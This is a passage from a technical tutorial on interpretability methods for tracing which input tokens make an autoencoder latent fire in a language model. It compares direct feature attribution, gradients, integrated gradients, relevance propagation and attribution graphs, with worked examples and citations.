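However, the traced path passes through a residual-stream latent that accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52. The autoencoder's error term accounts for 0.13, more than any single latent. The largest contributor to the chosen latent is an MLP layer, where the recursion can't continue. The example shows a possible route from "Dave", but not that most of the contribution came through it.

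Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both get past MLP layers by replacing them with transcoders. An active transcoder unit passes its pre-activation through unchanged, and that pre-activation is a weighted sum of the residual vector, so the splitting can continue. The contribution of an earlier unit $j$ to a later unit $i$ at the same position is

$$f_j \,(d_j \cdot w_i) ,$$

where $f_j$ is the earlier unit's activation, $d_j$ is its decoder vector and $w_i$ is the later unit's encoder row. To stop the number of paths from exploding, Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the strongest few at each step, which can discard a cause made of many weak paths. The results also describe a model with approximate MLP layers, and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce has no interpretable source.

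### A source position is not a source token

A large contribution from a position means that the vector there had the relevant content, but after the first layer, attention may have brought it there from a different token. In the Dave example, "is" receives the most credit although the word has little to do with Dave.

Kissane and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small that fires on a repeated token when an earlier copy came just after "and" or "or". For one text, DFA attributes the activation to "Flores" in "and Flores drove to". It assigns nothing to "and", although the latent's apparent meaning depends on that word as well as on the matching name. The model may have already stored at the position of "Flores" the information that "and" came before it, or "and" may have affected how much attention that position received.

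An intervention suggests that the model does use such information. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed all the names and the distances between them but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

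To test for this in a single text, a researcher can run the model on just a start token and the source token, take the source token's vector at the relevant layer and recompute the projected value. If the value barely changes, the token itself supplies the content. If it falls, say from 6 to 0.5, most of the content came from earlier text, and the search should continue from the source position. The embedding's share of the source vector is a less reliable test, because early MLP layers may have transformed the embedding without using any context.

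The risk grows with depth. In the two-layer model, each source vector had passed through only one attention layer before the second layer read it, so it had little chance to pick up information from other positions. Source positions in the three case studies therefore probably match meaningful words more closely than they would in the late layers of a large model.

### What frozen attention hides

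DFA takes the attention weights as given, so a token that determines where a head attends gets no credit unless the head also copies something from it. Repetition shows how serious this can be. Take a text of the form "A B … A", and a latent that fires on the second A when B should come next. Suppose the head gives B an attention weight of 0.9 and the projected value there is 6. DFA credits B with

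$$0.9 \times 6 = 5.4 .$$

The first A gets almost nothing. But the head found B because the position of B held the information that A came before it. If a researcher replaces the first A with another token, the weight on B may fall to 0.05, and the contribution becomes

$$0.05 \times 6 = 0.3 .$$

Replacing a token that received no credit removes 5.1 of the 5.4, or 94%, if the attention moves to positions that contribute nothing. If the researcher replaces B instead, the head may still attend to the same position, but B's content is gone, so the contribution falls to about zero. The latent depends on both tokens, but DFA identifies only the one that supplied the content.

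A drop of this size is realistic. Kissane and colleagues compared two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small on repeated sequences of the form "A B C … A B", where C should come next. They replaced an A with a random token, which left B repeated but broke the longer match. Average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in one head but was still 0.43 in the other. The same replacement can therefore affect a latent a great deal or very little, depending on which head feeds it.

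The forum report found the same dependence for the "board" latent. It used a text containing a repeated "motherboard" and changed the first "mother" to "chalk", which removed the repetition. Copying internal vectors between the two versions showed which ones the latent depended on. At the first "board", it depended on the output of a first-layer head that copies information from the preceding token, so DFA on the second layer would credit "board" rather than "mother".

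A token can also suppress a latent without making a negative contribution. Suppose a second A appears earlier in the text, followed by an unrelated token D, and the head divides its attention equally between B and D. B's contribution then falls from 5.4 to 2.7, while D contributes 0 because its projected value is 0. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the pattern for "board" was present but the latent did not fire, often because the text had a stronger repetition that pointed to another token.

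Researchers disagree about how much is lost by holding attention weights fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues accept that this hides part of the computation, but argue that what a head copies is extremely informative by itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write that for many prompts the missing part is the crux of the computation. Both can be right, because the loss depends on the latent. For a latent that fires on text about pets, a word like "dog" probably both attracts the attention and supplies the content, so fixing the weights loses little. For a latent that fires on repetition, one token attracts the attention and another supplies the content, so fixing the weights hides the first token's role.

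A simple precaution is to replace the few tokens just before the source token identified by DFA, and record the attention weight on the source as well as the latent's activation. If the weight drops sharply while the source's projected value stays the same, the replaced tokens affected where the head attended. This won't find every such token, because the current token and distant tokens that compete for attention also affect the weights.

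### Explaining why a head attended to a token

To find these tokens directly, a researcher can split the attention score, the number that enters the softmax. Leaving out a constant scale, the score is

$$S_{t,s} = x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_s ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and the key. If an autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of latents, multiplying out gives one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for biases and errors. With 50 active latents at each position, there are 2,500 pairs for one head and one source position.

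Ge and colleagues applied both kinds of split to a text that mentions "WebM" twice. Their latent fires on the second "Web" and promotes "M". Following what the head copied, they traced 35% of the activation to one latent for the first "M" and another 33% to seven related latents. When they split the attention score instead, the largest terms paired latents for "Web" at the target position with latents at "M" that mark "Web" as the preceding token. The same head needed a longer match in the replacement experiment, so the "in" before both copies of "WebM" may have mattered too.

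Kamath and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An attribution graph, a map of how latents influence one another, linked the prediction directly to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended there. Splitting the attention scores pointed to latents that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed these latents' contributions to the attention scores of selected heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

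They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, an experiment on one head can underestimate its role, even though DFA gives its observed contribution exactly.

Sometimes a few pairs of latents account for most of a score. For one route between attention heads in the John and Mary task, Kissane and colleagues found that eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts. Terms involving an autoencoder's error explained about 15%.

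The score alone doesn't determine the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but have no automatic way to find the important competitors. Training an autoencoder on attention outputs doesn't solve the problem either. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that the latents of such an autoencoder do not help explain how attention patterns form, and that how each latent is divided among heads varies from prompt to prompt.

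Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components. HeadVis, an open-source tool from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows latents' contributions to where a head attends and to what it copies.

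Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, combine both kinds of contribution in one score per token. Their method, UNPACK, works backwards from a prediction. At each attention head, it divides credit among source positions, then among the earlier components that raised the attention score there. It can also follow the query, and it continues through MLP layers by treating each neuron's input as a similar score. It needs one forward pass and no additional training.

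In GPT-2 Small, UNPACK gave the correct name the most credit on 97% of 100 prompts like the one about John and Mary. The first mention of the repeated name kept strong credit while the second lost it. This contrast did not appear in control sentences with three different names. The pattern also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Unlike DFA, UNPACK is not exact. After the first step, its default version divides credit among positions by attention weight alone, so a position with a lot of attention but little relevant content could receive too much credit. Chen and colleagues evaluated it on one task and traced predicted words, not latents. To trace a latent, a researcher could start from its encoder row, but would need to check the resulting scores by replacing tokens.

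## Tracing the activation back to the input with gradients

Direct feature attribution cannot split an MLP layer's contribution to a latent among the tokens, and it assigns no credit to a token that only affects where a head attends. Gradients handle both cases, but they give estimates, whereas direct feature attribution gives an exact sum. The gradient of a latent's pre-activation with respect to a token's embedding measures how quickly the pre-activation would change if that embedding changed slightly. One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, computes this gradient for every token in the text.

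### Gradient-times-activation

The gradient for one token is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Its dot product with the embedding gives one score per token:

$$G_s = e_s \cdot \frac{\partial p_i(t)}{\partial e_s} .$$

This is gradient-times-activation, which many papers call gradient times input when they apply it to embeddings. For example, if the embedding of "dog" were (2, 1) and the gradient there were (3, −1), the score for "dog" would be $2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. Tokens after the target position must score exactly zero because of the causal mask, so a nonzero score there means the code has a bug.

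The score estimates the result of an ablation. For a small change $\delta$ to the embedding, a straight-line approximation gives

$$p_i(t)\big|_{e_s+\delta} \approx p_i(t)\big|_{e_s} + \delta \cdot \frac{\partial p_i(t)}{\partial e_s} .$$

Replacing the embedding with a zero vector sets $\delta = -e_s$, so the predicted drop is $G_s$. For a replacement word with embedding $r$, the predicted drop is $(e_s - r) \cdot \partial p_i(t)/\partial e_s$. Multiplying the same gradient by the whole embedding table therefore estimates the effect of every substitute without running the model again. These estimates are only good for small changes to the embedding, and swapping one word for another rarely makes a small change.

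Attribution patching applies the same approximation to internal vectors, such as a layer's output. It approximates activation patching, which copies a component's value from a run on one text into a run on another and measures what changes, with a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). A researcher can also use it on the residual vector at position $s$ in a middle layer, but the score then applies to the position rather than to the token there.

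The chain rule also works for many latents together. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, studied a model that classifies patients with Alzheimer's disease. They multiply the gradient of each latent's activation with respect to the input by an importance weight $\psi_i$, then sum over latents. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the gradient for a single latent. They evaluate the explanations for sparsity and stability, which doesn't show whether the highlighted inputs caused the activation.

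### When the gradient is zero

When a latent is off, the gradient of its activation is zero, so it is better to differentiate the pre-activation, which still has a gradient. This also lets a researcher look for tokens that keep the latent from firing. For a top-k autoencoder, the gradient of the margin $p_i(t) - c_i(t)$ accounts for competition between latents, as long as the same competitor would still set $c_i$ after the input changes.

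A gradient can also be close to zero because an effect has levelled off, which is called saturation. Attention weights saturate in this way. In the "A B … A" example from the discussion of direct feature attribution, a head gave B a weight of 0.9, and B contributed 5.4 to the latent. Replacing the first A lowered the weight to 0.05 and removed 5.1. The derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.09 at the original weight. Even if the replacement changes the attention score linearly, the gradient estimate of the drop is 2.8. If the weight had started at 0.99 and still fallen to 0.05, the true drop would be 5.6 and the estimate 0.45. Gradients therefore attribute some of the activation to a token that directs attention, but the attribution shrinks as the attention weight approaches 1.

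Duplicated evidence causes the same problem. Suppose "dog" and "vet" each supply one unit of evidence for a pets latent, and the pre-activation rises by 6 for the first unit but no further. The result depends on which text the researcher uses to compute the gradient:

| Where the gradient comes from | "dog" | "vet" | Sum | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removing one word |
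| A baseline with neither word | 6 | 6 | 12 | Adding one word |
| An average over the path between them | 3 | 3 | 6 | Each word's share of the total |

Each row is correct for what it estimates, but published methods compute the gradient on different texts. Jafari and colleagues use the original input, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the altered one. Two papers can therefore use nearly the same formula and measure different things.

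### Why normalisation can cancel the score

Each layer of a transformer normalises the vector it reads, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Doubling the vector therefore changes nothing. But gradient times input measures the effect of scaling a vector up or down, so at a normalisation step it measures exactly the change that has no effect. If $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every positive $c$, differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

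$$x \cdot \nabla f(x) = 0 .$$

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a latent's input is the first entry, 0.6. The gradient of that entry with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying this entry by entry with the original vector gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero, although the latent received 0.6.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the general result for layer normalisation in *XAI for Transformers*. The denominator includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero, so a fraction $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \text{variance})$ of the total attribution remains. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, this fraction is about 0.001%.

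In a model with one attention layer, this would reduce the score of every earlier token to zero, because an earlier token can affect the target position only through its normalised vector, and scaling its embedding doesn't change that vector. In deeper models the cancellation is only partial, because later layers receive the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs.

The fix is to treat the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, holding the length at 5 changes the gradient to (0.2, 0) and the score to the correct 0.6. Ali and colleagues also found that attention heads keep the scores from adding up correctly, because a head's weights depend on the same inputs that they multiply. They proposed freezing the attention weights too. Both changes take only a few lines of code, and most later methods include them.

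### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $e'$ to the real input $e$:

$$\text{IG}_s = (e_s - e'_s) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_i(t)}{\partial e_s}\bigg|_{e' + \alpha (e - e')} d\alpha .$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real text at $\alpha = 1$. In the example with "dog" and "vet", the gradient for each word is 6 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each word scores 3.

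The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the whole difference between the two inputs:

$$\sum_s \text{IG}_s = p_i(t)\big|_{e} - p_i(t)\big|_{e'} .$$

This holds because each small step along the path changes the pre-activation by the sum of every token's gradient times its step, and the steps together cover the full distance. The sum includes the current token, so the scores also divide the pre-activation between that token and the earlier text. In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over several points. If the scores don't add up to the measured difference, the researcher needs more points.

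Completeness helps catch numerical errors, but it doesn't prove that the division among tokens is right. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that applies to integrated gradients and any other method that is both complete and linear. The theorem shows that such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the input. A token's score is therefore a reason to test that token by replacing it, and the test is still necessary however high the score is.

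### Choosing a baseline for the path

The scores explain the difference in the latent's activation between the text and the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters as much as it does for ablation. A zero baseline causes a problem with normalisation. Multiplying every embedding by 0.5 or 0.1 leaves the first layer's normalised inputs unchanged, so the layer receives each token at full strength until $\alpha$ is almost zero. Much of the change in the latent may occur between the baseline and the first point on the path, where a coarse average would miss it. The completeness check should reveal this error, and freezing the normalisation denominators at their original values avoids it.

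Another text of the same length is often a better baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, and uses zero when no suitable pair is available. Its integration paths run between the values of internal components, but the same idea works for embeddings. If the baseline differs from the text in only one word, every other token scores zero, and by completeness that word's score equals the effect of replacing it. Ordinary ablation gives the same number with a single extra run. Integrated gradients are worth the extra computation only when many words change together and the researcher wants to divide the effect among them.

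Most language models have no input that represents missing text, so any baseline is a compromise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, Steerling-8B. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is an input the model saw in training that carries no information about the token it hides. This baseline isn't available for GPT-2, Gemma or Llama, which were trained to predict the next token.

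### Ten steps with fixed attention

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides GPT-2 Small's residual stream into subspaces, groups of directions that each hold one kind of information, such as the previous token or the topic. Interpreting a subspace is almost the same problem as explaining a latent. Huang and Hahn collected texts that produced similar vectors in a subspace and looked for what the texts had in common. When the relevant information came from far back in the text, they used integrated gradients to highlight the tokens responsible.

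Their procedure started from the vectors that enter the first layer:

1. Multiply these vectors by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, which gives ten inputs on a path from zero.
2. Run the model on each input with all attention weights fixed at the values from the original text.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the resulting subspace vector and the one they wanted to explain.
4. Average the gradients of this similarity, multiply by the original vectors, and divide by the total so that the scores sum to one.

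They fixed the attention weights because this gave more plausible highlights in practice. They wanted to emphasise the information that attention moved between tokens and ignore how the model computed the attention weights.

Huang and Hahn warn that the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token and that readers should use them cautiously. Normalisation may be part of the reason, since they started from zero and don't mention freezing the denominators, but they did not test this. Scaling the current token's vector changes the residual stream at the target position directly, while the first layer reads earlier tokens only after normalising them.

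Their target, cosine similarity, also differs from a latent in that it ignores a vector's length and cannot exceed 1. When the text is the one that produced the vector, the similarity is already 1 at the last step, so the gradient there is zero. A latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum with no upper limit. The study gives good reason to distrust a default setup of ten steps from zero, but it doesn't show how well integrated gradients work on latents.

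### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, starts with the value to be explained and passes it backwards one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how each layer divides what it receives among its inputs, and the total should stay the same throughout. Early versions for transformers applied the method's rules inside attention but skipped the activation functions in MLP layers.

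Current versions run as an ordinary backward pass with a few changed gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the efficient form of AttnLRP, a 2024 method for transformers, as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. For a latent, the score of token $s$ is

$$R_s = e_s \cdot \widetilde{\nabla}_{e_s}\, p_i(t) ,$$

where the tilde marks the modified gradient. Jafari and colleagues list the changes that their method, RelP, uses:

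| Operation | Ordinary calculation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide by a quantity computed from the vector | Hold the denominator constant |
| Activation function | Multiply $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$ | Hold the factor constant |
| Attention | Weight the source vectors | Hold the weights constant |
| Multiplicative gate | Multiply two computed values | Halve the gradient |

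The second change corrects a distortion in MLP layers. Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. Treating the factor as a constant makes the gradient 0.88, so gradient times input gives 1.76, the same as the output.

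The last change prevents double counting. If a gate of 3 multiplies a value of 2, the output is 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to the gate and 6 to the value, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient assigns 3 to each.

Jafari and colleagues measured how closely scores from RelP and attribution patching matched the effects of real activation patching, using eight models and 100 pairs of prompts from the John and Mary task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The residual stream result is somewhat surprising, because patching there also changes where later heads attend, and RelP ignores that. On this task at least, removing noise from the gradient seems to have helped more than keeping the effects on attention.

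Arora, Wu and colleagues, who developed RelP concurrently, compared it with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. RelP did better in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. But it was no better for sparse autoencoder latents in the residual stream, the kind that most public autoencoders provide. *Matryoshka Attribution* suggests that gradient methods can be improved on. It trained a mask to learn which components a task needs, and the mask outperformed gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP on a public benchmark. However, training a mask takes many examples of a task, so it can't directly replace gradient methods for explaining a single firing.

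All these tests measured how components affect the model's output. A gradient traced back to the input from a middle-layer latent crosses fewer layers than one traced from the output, so it should be less noisy, but the published comparisons don't establish that.

### Linearising MLP layers

A 2024 forum report describes the most detailed tests on latents themselves. It studies five latents in small models with one or two layers, using autoencoders trained on MLP activations or outputs. It differentiates each latent's pre-activation with respect to the vector entering the MLP layer. This treats the layer as linear near one input and turns the latent into a direction in the residual stream. A researcher can then compare that direction with every token's embedding, or use it in place of the encoder row to divide attention's contribution among heads and source tokens.

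One of the latents fired on "is" in writing about religion and politics. The direction matched the embeddings of "is" and other forms of "to be". One attention head contributed to the latent's activation from "is" itself, and another from words such as "spirit" and "Plato". In a ranking of the whole vocabulary by how much the second head would contribute for each token, the top tokens included "mythology", "soul" and "Divine". The method separated the word that the latent fires on from the earlier words that set the context.

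It also predicted a trigger that was missing from the usual list of top examples. A latent that seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark had a high predicted score for a Hindi character. When tested on a prompt containing that character, the latent fired on it, though less strongly.

The method failed on a latent for the "'t" in words like "doesn't". In one example, tokens other than the start token contributed only 0.34 through attention, so context seemed hardly to matter. But when the researchers replaced attention's output with the output from a text where the latent was off, the activation changed by 1.12. They suggest that the MLP layer may respond nonlinearly to attention, which the approximation misses.

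They compared each component's estimated contribution with the effect of setting its output to zero, using 200 of each latent's strongest examples and 200 spread over its whole range. The two measures agreed fairly well on the strongest examples but less well over the full range, where agreement dropped sharply for the latent in the two-layer model.

For the two-layer latent, gradients from the 24 strongest of 48 examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with one another. The similarity was 0.31 among the 24 weakest and 0.11 between the two groups. A gradient taken on a text where a latent fires is therefore a poor guide to a similar text where it does not.

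The method can also poorly predict the effect of a large change to the same text. For the two-layer latent, it predicted that replacing a quotation mark with "VERY" would raise the activation. When the MLP layer's input was moved gradually in that direction, the activation rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The path between two embeddings passes through vectors that don't correspond to real tokens, which is also a concern for integrated gradients.

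The paper recommends freezing the normalisation, but its results are mixed. Freezing brought the scores closer to the ablation results for two latents, made little difference for one and moved them further away for two. For one of the last two, a latent for the phrase "it is", the scores stopped matching the ablations altogether. This is probably because setting a component to zero changes the length of the vector, and therefore the denominator, which freezing holds fixed. The models were very small, and a single token makes up much of the residual stream in such models, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones. Computing the scores both ways and testing any token on which they disagree takes little compute.

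### Attribution graphs

Replacing MLP layers with transcoders removes the need to linearise them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose units read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It then froze the attention weights and normalisation denominators, so that each active unit's pre-activation is a linear sum of contributions from the token embeddings, earlier units and error nodes. An error node is the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Adding the errors back makes the substitute model match the original exactly on the given text.

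The direct contribution of the token at position $s$ to a unit with encoder row $w_i$ at position $t$ is

$$A_{s \to i} = e_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, w_i .$$

The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ is a gradient computed with MLP outputs, attention weights and denominators held constant. It covers every route from the embedding to the unit through attention heads and the residual stream, including routes through several heads in turn. The formula requires only an encoder row and a position, so it would also work for a sparse autoencoder latent that reads the residual stream.

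Routes that pass through an MLP layer appear as contributions from earlier units, which the researcher also has to trace back. Suppose a pets latent has a pre-activation of 8, ignoring biases. The embedding of "dog" contributes 2 directly, an earlier unit at the position of "dog" contributes 4.5, and error nodes contribute 1.5. If 80% of the earlier unit's input comes from the embedding and 20% from other error nodes, the total contribution from "dog" is $2 + 0.8 \times 4.5 = 5.6$. The remaining 2.4 comes from error nodes, so the graph cannot assign it to any token.

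Error nodes have a position and a layer but no inputs, so the graph can't show whether an error at the position of "dog" contains information about "dog" or about something several sentences earlier. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show which words had activated the units for refusal. Transcoders are least reliable on unusual text, where researchers often most want an explanation.

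Even without large errors, the graph describes a substitute for the model that might compute the same values differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing some units and checking whether others responded as the graph predicted. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it. Because a path from the input embeddings to a late latent crosses most of the network, its individual steps can be trusted more than the total for the whole path.

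The graphs also show only active units by default, so a researcher who wants to study why a latent failed to fire has to add it by hand. If nobody has released a set of transcoders for the model, training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a set with two million units for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU.

### Including the attention pattern

Attribution graphs, RelP and Huang and Hahn's method all freeze attention, so like direct feature attribution, they miss tokens that only affect where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues extend attribution graphs to cover this effect by adding their breakdown of attention scores into pairs of latents. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also from 2025, looks for low-dimensional signals in a token's vector that a head uses to determine where to attend, and proves that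 these signals causally affect the attention pattern. Lee and colleagues similarly find that high attention scores arise when features of the query and the key align in the same low-dimensional subspace. Each of these methods explains a head's attention, but a researcher would still have to connect the result to a particular latent and trace it back to the input tokens.

A rougher approach needs no additional training. The researcher computes gradient-times-activation twice, once with attention frozen and once with gradients flowing through the attention weights, keeping the normalisation frozen both times. The difference between a token's two scores estimates how much it affects the latent by changing where heads attend. In the text "A B … A", the first A should score close to zero with attention frozen and higher without. Because attention weights saturate, the estimate may be far too small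 when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. A large difference is a good reason to replace that token and measure the latent again, but a small one doesn't rule the token out.

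## When the methods disagree and how to check a result

Different methods can give the same word very different scores, even when all of them work as intended. How the scores differ often shows how words combine to make a latent fire. This is easy to see with an invented latent, because you can work out each method's scores by hand.

### One latent and three possible rules

Suppose a latent fires on "of" in a text that mentions a vet and then a dog, and that its pre-activation $p$ must exceed 3 for it to fire. Let $c$ stand for the current token, $v$ for "vet" and $d$ for "dog". Each equals 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, and no other word matters. The model might combine them in any of these ways:

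- Additive: $p = c + 2v + 2d$, so each word adds 2.
- Redundant: $p = c + 4\min(1, v+d)$, so either word is enough.
- Joint: $p = c + 4vd$, so the latent needs both words.

All three rules give 5 for the full text and 1 for the current token alone. The table shows what the other methods find.

| Measurement | Additive | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation test, adding "dog" and then "vet" to the current token | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5 |
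| Drop in $p$ from removing one word | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Drop in $p$ from removing both words | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-times-activation for $c$, $v$, $d$ | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero for $c$, $v$, $d$ | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Integrated gradients give the same answer every time. The path from zero multiplies $c$, $v$ and $d$ by a number $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. Under the additive rule, the gradient for each word is always 2. Under the redundant rule, it is 4 until $v+d$ reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Under the joint rule, the gradient for "vet" is $4d$, which equals $4\alpha$. The scores for "vet" are therefore

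$$\int_0^1 2\,d\alpha = 2, \qquad \int_0^{1/2} 4\,d\alpha = 2, \qquad \int_0^1 4\alpha\,d\alpha = 2 .$$

The scores for "dog" are the same, and the current token always scores 1.

Other complete methods have the same limitation. If the scores must add up to 5, the current token gets 1, and the method treats the two words alike, then each word has to get 2. RelP's rules give this result, and so does KernelSHAP, which estimates a word's average effect over every order in which the words could be added. These scores divide the total correctly, but they don't show how the words interact.

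The sum of the gradient-times-activation scores is more informative. It is 5 under the additive rule, 1 under the redundant rule and 9 under the joint rule. A sum far below the true value suggests redundancy, and one far above it suggests that words work jointly. In a real model, normalisation and other nonlinear steps also affect the sum, so such a gap is only a reason to test further.

The result of direct feature attribution depends on where the model combines the words. If an MLP layer at the target position computes the minimum or the product, the method doesn't divide the 4 between the words. Attention could also produce the redundant rule by itself. For example, a head might attend only to "vet" and "dog", each with a projected value of 4. When both are present, each gets a weight of 0.5 and contributes 2. When one is missing, the other gets all the weight and contributes 4. Attention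 could produce the joint rule too, if the head attends to "dog" only when "vet" came before it. Direct feature attribution would then give "dog" 4 and "vet" nothing.

### Which tests to combine

If removing "dog" doesn't change the latent's activation, "dog" could be irrelevant or "vet" could duplicate it, so identifying the rule takes more than one test. Each pair of tests listed in the next table is enough to identify it.

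| Pair of tests | Additive | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing one word; drop from removing both | 2; 4 | 0; 4 | 4; 4 |
| Drop from removing one word; rise from adding one to the current token | 2; 2 | 0; 4 | 4; 0 |
| Integrated gradients for one word; drop from removing it | 2; 2 | 2; 0 | 2; 4 |
| Gradient for one word in the full text; gradient at zero | 2; 2 | 0; 4 | 4; 0 |

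Comparing integrated gradients with single removals is a good way to find words that may have a duplicate elsewhere in the text, because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which two words duplicate each other, as they would to remove both.

The truncation test also needs a partner. A curve of 1, 5, 5 fits the redundant rule, but it also fits a latent that responds to "dog" and ignores "vet". Similarly, 1, 1, 5 fits the joint rule and a latent that ignores "dog". Removing "dog" from the full text distinguishes them, because it provides the one combination that the truncation test skips, "vet" without "dog". With all four combinations, the researcher can calculate the interaction between the words:

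$$p(v,d) - p(v) - p(d) + p(\text{neither}) .$$

This is $5-3-3+1=0$ for the additive rule, $5-5-5+1=-4$ for the redundant rule and $5-1-1+1=4$ for the joint rule.

Arora and colleagues note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. Testing every combination of ten words takes 1,024 runs, and twenty words take over a million, so it is best to test combinations only among the few words that at least one method has identified as important.

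Pruning a text one word at a time can hide redundancy. Suppose a latent fires as long as the text contains either "vet" or "dog". A search that tests "vet" first will remove it, because the latent still fires, and then keep "dog" as essential. A search that tests "dog" first will keep "vet" instead. Running the search in both orders and comparing the results reveals the redundancy.

### Redundant and joint causes in real models

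*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same difference for components inside a model. Replacing a component's value with one from an altered prompt tests whether the original value was necessary. Restoring the original value during a run on the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient. If an output needs two components together, replacing either one disrupts the output, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the output, but replacing only one has no effect.

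They also warn that redundancy is often partial. In some models, backup attention heads take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, but one study they cite found that the backups made up for only about 70% of the lost effect. Two words may be partly redundant in the same way. If removing "dog" lowers the pre-activation by a small but consistent amount, it is still worth removing "dog" together with related words.

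Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in GPT-2 Small, using the task with sentences about John and Mary. They ran one search for connections that mattered when replaced and another for connections that mattered when restored. They classified a connection as joint if only the replacement search found it, redundant if only the restoration search did, and additive if both did.

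The researchers then removed one or two connections leading into the same component, 30 times per component, and measured the change in the model's predictions. For joint connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For additive connections, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one redundant connection changed little, but this is weak confirmation because they had classified connections as redundant partly for that reason. The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps more than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label, so they kept the two numbers about equal.

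Joint connections usually came from components with different functions, and redundant ones almost always came from components with the same function. If words behave like components, two words on the same topic are likely to be redundant, while words with different roles, such as the "chalk" and "board" that make the "board" latent fire, are more likely to work jointly. This is only a guide to which words to test together, because the study examined components and predictions.

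### What activation alone hides

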